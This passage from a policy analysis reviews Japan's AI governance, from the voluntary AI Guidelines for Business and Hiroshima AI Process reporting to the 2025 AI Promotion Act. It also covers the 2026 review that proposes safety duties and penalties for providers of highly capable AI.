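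The guidelines draw mainly on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, whose three values became their basic philosophy. The drafters kept six of the seven principles more or less unchanged, split the seventh, which combined fairness, accountability and transparency, into three, and added safety, for a total of ten. They took a further list of principles, for companies that deal with advanced systems, from the Hiroshima AI Process. In the slides *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, the industry ministry official Iino (2024) also credits the Tentative Summary with the idea that companies need "guardrails" as they adopt AI.

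The ministries have revised the guidelines as promised, issuing version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, with new material on agents and on AI that controls robots and other machines. Yearly updates are much faster than most legislation, though slower than AI development. They also don't guarantee precision. Shortly before version 1.2 came out, a member of the industry ministry's panel pointed out that the security passage recommended only "reasonable" measures given current technology, and wanted concrete examples, such as running AI in an isolated environment.

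More detail makes the text longer, and the two ministries' summary of the 2026 changes notes concern about local governments and small businesses that are only starting to manage AI risks. The government was considering a handbook and a chatbot to help them (Minoda, 2026).

### Does anyone check?

Council members raised the main objection, which concerned compliance, before either set of rules was finished. At the September 2023 meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), one member asked who would make sure companies followed a code of conduct, noting that the drafters of a European AI treaty were discussing independent supervisory bodies. Another member expected people to ask what the state would do when a company failed in its responsibilities. Hideki Murai, who led the AI Strategy Team, promised to study ways of securing compliance.

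The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *News & Updates* page describes the OECD framework as a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance" with the code. The OECD, however, does not review or verify reports before publishing them, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance. Any checking is left to readers, and the format makes it hard. The first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues found them difficult to compare because companies disagreed about what they were supposed to describe, and recommended stronger verification. Version 2.0 adds tick-box answers, which should make reports easier to compare but do not show whether the answers are true.

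Defenders reply that companies have their own reasons to behave well. Ichikawa argues that soft law may work in Japan because most businesses there accept such norms as part of their relationship with government, but concedes that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious actors will ignore them. The argument also depends on a Japanese business culture that does not bind the American companies building most of the leading models. Reputation and customers matter more to those companies. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, which draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, describes companies writing for several audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. A company that signs a public statement also gives journalists, rivals and its own staff grounds to criticise it if it breaks its commitments.

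This reply is partly convincing, but companies have resisted having their reports ranked or scored, the step that would strengthen it most. According to Bogen and colleagues, when University of Tokyo researchers suggested the idea, the people they interviewed objected. Without scores or outside checks, a careful company gains little advantage over one that only writes a good report.

There is little evidence on whether the code changes what developers do. Many large developers will answer questions in public without a legal duty, and the communications ministry says that some found the exercise useful internally. Nobody has shown that the code led a developer to run an extra test or delay a release. The companies that report are also likely to be those that already had good practices to describe.

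Some of the effort may come from hard law. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 touch on matters that EU rules also cover. The match was strong or partial for 58 percent of those questions, or just under half of the total. A company that has gathered evidence for European regulators can reuse much of it in a voluntary report, which makes reporting easier. Japan's voluntary system may therefore work best for companies that Europe already regulates.

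## The case for legislation, and the AI Promotion Act of 2025

The voluntary rules gave the government no way to deal with a developer that ignored them. In February 2024, two months before ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business, an LDP working group published a concept paper proposing a law to regulate developers of the largest foundation models. The law would have covered only developers designated by the state. They would have had to test their models for dangers, let outsiders look for weaknesses, publish what the models could and could not do, and report to the government, which could have penalised those that refused to comply. American companies had already made similar promises to the White House, and the law would have made such commitments binding in Japan.

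In May, officials on the AI Strategy Team also considered binding rules for the largest models. Very few companies train models of that size, so the rules would have affected almost no Japanese businesses. But the government would have had to decide which models were covered and enforce the rules against American companies.

### Why the government chose a lighter law

In July 2024, the AI Strategy Council set up a study group to examine whether Japan needed an AI law. Yutaka Matsuo chaired both bodies. The study group included a member from a consumer advisers' association, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), whereas nobody on the Council had represented consumers. The government adopted a draft of the interim report on 26 December. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to submit a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, at an early date, Jiji Press reported.

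The final version, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), stated that the state should respect companies' own efforts and regulate by law only where it could not expect those efforts to work. It started from existing law, matching 14 kinds of risk with statutes that already applied. It also cited real cases, including people who put celebrities' faces into sexual videos (defamation and copyright infringement) or used generative AI to write a computer virus (a Penal Code offence).

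Existing laws were a poor match for some risks. For the risk that a person becomes absorbed in talking to an AI and dies by suicide, the members could list only the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which deals with public policy and not with how companies design chatbots. They wrote "none" for the risk that people lose control of an AI with general human-level abilities.

The members also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a strict law might deter them from useful research and products. This is plausible, but an odd argument against the LDP's proposal, because a law for the largest developers would mainly have bound foreign companies. The members themselves noted that these companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan.

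They also doubted that the state could use size to decide which models to regulate. The EU applies extra duties to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and an American order had used 10²⁶, but some newer models performed well without being large. That is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but a regulator could still identify dangerous models by testing what they can do, as an expert advising the government suggested in 2026, according to 日本時事新聞.

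The members' view of penalties turned out to matter most. They expected a legal duty to have some effect on companies at home and abroad even without penalties, but gave no example. The withdrawal of the American order on 20 January 2025 cannot explain this caution, because the December draft had already limited regulation to cases where voluntary efforts would fail.

The members still wanted a law quickly. They cited a KPMG survey of 17 countries in which only 13 percent of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among the countries surveyed, while 77 percent wanted regulation. They mostly proposed better coordination, government guidelines and a legal basis for asking companies for information. Their stated goal, in the AI Strategic Council/AI Institutional Study Group's *Overviews of Interim Report*, was to make Japan "the friendliest country in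 the world for developing and implementing AI".

The public had four weeks from 27 December to comment on the draft. The Cabinet Office counted 4,557 comments, 93 percent of them from individuals. The 38 organisations that responded included groups representing newspapers, record companies, composers and animators. Creators had little to gain from the bill, because the study group had left copyright to other parts of government. The comments probably had little effect on the bill's basic design. A Cabinet Office document dated January 2025 already explained the bill article by article, and the first ten articles covered the same subjects in the same order as in the final Act.

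### What the Act requires

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) is the English translation. The Act's purpose, under Article 1, is to promote AI to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy. Article 2 defines AI broadly, as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and has no separate category for large or dangerous models. The principles in Article 3 include keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan. Another is transparency, because wrongful or inappropriate use could help criminals, leak personal data or infringe copyright.

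The Act assigns most duties to the state, which must plan AI policy, support research, share computing facilities and datasets, train people and help write international norms. Article 13 requires the state to issue guidelines in line with those norms, which connects the Act to the Hiroshima AI Process without turning the Hiroshima code into law.

Article 7 applies to any business that develops AI products, provides them or uses AI in its work. These businesses should "endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The cooperation clause is the closest the Act comes to imposing an obligation on companies, but what it requires depends on the measures officials later choose, and companies face no penalty for refusing.

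Under Article 16, the state must follow trends in AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and consider responses. It can then give companies and others guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures". That phrase does not give the state any power to impose fines or issue orders.

Articles 19 to 28 set up the AI Strategic Headquarters. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the AI minister are deputies, and all other ministers are members. The Headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for documents and explanations, and can ask anyone else when it finds this "particularly necessary". Under Article 18 it drafts the AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet then decides on. This arrangement gives AI policy more political weight than the old strategies had. But the Cabinet Office still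 does the daily work, so the Headquarters does not by itself end the reliance on short-term staff that Ichikawa criticised.

### One case under the Act

If people in Japan use a foreign company's image generator to make sexual pictures of real women without their consent, officials can treat this as an infringement of rights under Article 16. They can ask the company how its filters work, how many complaints it has had and what it plans to change, and the company must cooperate under Article 7. In the interim report, the study group wanted foreign companies to be subject to the same rules as Japanese ones and suggested contacting them through their branches or representatives in Japan.

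Officials can then advise the company to block certain requests and warn the public. The Act does not mention naming a company, though the power to provide information seems broad enough to let ministers publish what they found. If the company refuses to answer or change its product, the Act gives officials no further powers.

Any stronger action requires another law. Prosecutors can charge a person who spreads the pictures with defamation or distributing obscene material, or use the child pornography law if the victim is a child. A victim can sue under the Civil Code, and a separate law covers content on online platforms that infringes people's rights. Most of these laws target the person who made or posted a picture, or the site that carried it, and put much less pressure on the company that built the generator.

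The government faced a similar problem in January 2026, when it inquired into images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Article 16 fits such a case fairly well because particular people have already been harmed. It is less suited to a model that could help someone attack a power grid but has not yet done so.

### Too weak or too heavy

Two of the study group's expectations were in question by late 2026. A government working group reviewing the Act first met on 28 October. According to 日本時事新聞, one member said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time for binding rules on some kinds of disclosure. Another doubted that Article 16 let the state ask for reports when harm was likely but had not yet happened.

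The working group reported in its outline of 18 November that some businesses had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞. The group did not name the businesses or count the refusals, so it is impossible to tell how common the problem was. But even a few refusals weaken the claim that a duty works without a penalty, since the companies that refuse are likely to be the ones officials most need to hear from.

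Supporters of the light approach can reply that Japan does punish misuse of AI, but under other statutes. In 2026, for example, the Diet amended the privacy law to let companies pass on personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work. The amendment also introduced penalties for companies that break these conditions. A narrow rule like this specifies exactly what a company must not do, which would be hard to achieve in a general AI law, but it does not help with dangers that no existing statute covers.

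Businesses have complained from the opposite position, though more about process and uncertainty than about the Act's cost. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, objected that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft second AI Basic Plan. It said officials had handled the Act's guidelines in a similar way. The complaint is fair because companies have a legal duty to cooperate with government measures and should have time to read them first. Members of the 2026 working group also warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule applied to them.

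The burden argument is a weak objection to the 2025 Act, which does not require companies to file reports, test models or get approval, and does not provide for fines. The argument is stronger against the amendments the government began drafting in 2026.

### Two Basic Plans in seven months

The Headquarters took over the Council's work through a new expert panel, which had a basis in law and first met on 19 September 2025. Matsuo chaired the panel, and all eight Council members attended the first meeting, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. The panel also included other experts, such as executives from the AI developers Sakana AI and ABEJA and the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute.

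The Headquarters issued the guidelines required by Article 13 on 19 December 2025, and the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan four days later. The plan's theme was "Trustworthy AI". The government promised to start with its own use of AI, and has since been introducing an in-house generative AI system, GENAI, for 180,000 public employees.

Ministers replaced the plan within seven months. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, they published a draft revision in June 2026 because of the growing danger of cyberattacks that use AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps the 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI but covers AI agents at much greater length. In it, ministers promised to use Article 16 more quickly, check important government systems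 for weaknesses with the help of the most capable models, and review the Act. They also admitted that Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment by 2025, but this is weak evidence about whether the Act works, because it had been fully in force for only four months of that year.

According to the Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said on 10 July 2026 that the Act needed to be reviewed so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. She also promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which Japan had set up in February 2024, after Britain and the United States had created similar institutes, to develop ways of testing AI and write safety guidance. The Act does not mention the institute, so it gives the institute's staff no power to demand access to a model.

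New rules had support even within the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, which advises the government on modernising regulation. In June, seven of its members wrote that reform for the AI era should include new or stricter rules where the risks justify them.

### The review of 2026

Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review the law in light of international trends and social change, but sets no date. The working group started barely a year after the Act came fully into force. Its seven members include Atsushi Okada from the Council. They had to consider which AI the law should cover and how to enforce it abroad, two of the questions Okada had raised in 2023.

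In the November outline, the members kept the Act's general approach. They wrote that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate, and that existing laws and guidelines should continue to cover most risks. They proposed an exception for highly capable AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, or that might cause grave disruption by behaving unexpectedly.

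| | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Outline of 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | All that develop, provide or use AI in business | Providers of highly capable AI services, including foreign ones with a certain level of use in Japan |
| Main duties | Cooperate with government measures | Take safety measures and report serious harm |
| Powers of the state | Study, guidance, advice and information | Also demand reports, make recommendations and issue orders |
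| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or disobeying orders |
| AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned | A larger role, set out in law |

The penalties would be indirect. If a provider neglected safety, the state would first ask for a report or recommend a change, and could punish the company only if it failed to comply with its reporting duties or an order. This approach suits a field in which nobody has settled what adequate safety measures are. But it could be slow, and at the October meeting someone raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake.

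The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and risk reports every six months. It also wanted reports under the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process to count towards the legal duty. Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government not to impose duties before a model's release. It wanted incident reporting to focus on cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, feared that local companies would carry the whole burden if the law did not work against foreign ones.

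The members included foreign services in their outline. They also promised to respect trade secrets, keep the rules consistent with those of other countries, and avoid filing and reporting procedures that duplicate those in other laws. They went further than Google wanted on one important point, because they thought the state must be able to collect information when serious harm is likely, not only after it occurs. That would fix a weakness in Article 16. But the outline covers companies that provide AI as a service, so it may not reach a model that a developer uses only in-house. Members also raised the problem of publicly downloadable models whose developer is unknown.

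Because of its narrow scope, the amendment would do little about the image generator in the earlier example. People who find the Act too weak against deepfakes, unfair hiring software or copyright infringement would still have to rely on other laws.

On 27 November, officials presented an outline of the bill. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which carries a Jiji Press story, reports that providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives a maximum fine of ¥100 million, or about $628,000, and a maximum prison term of one year, and adds that officials could inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. Jiji's story doesn't include these figures, so they should be treated with some caution. If they are right, the fine would be small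 for the companies concerned, and inspections and public orders would probably worry a large developer more. By comparison, the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, and American state laws such as California's allow penalties of up to $1 million.

At the end of November, the government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, but it had not announced a date. The working group's outline also did not specify how capable a model must be before the new duties apply. The same problem of where to draw the line had helped make the study group reluctant to support binding rules two years earlier.
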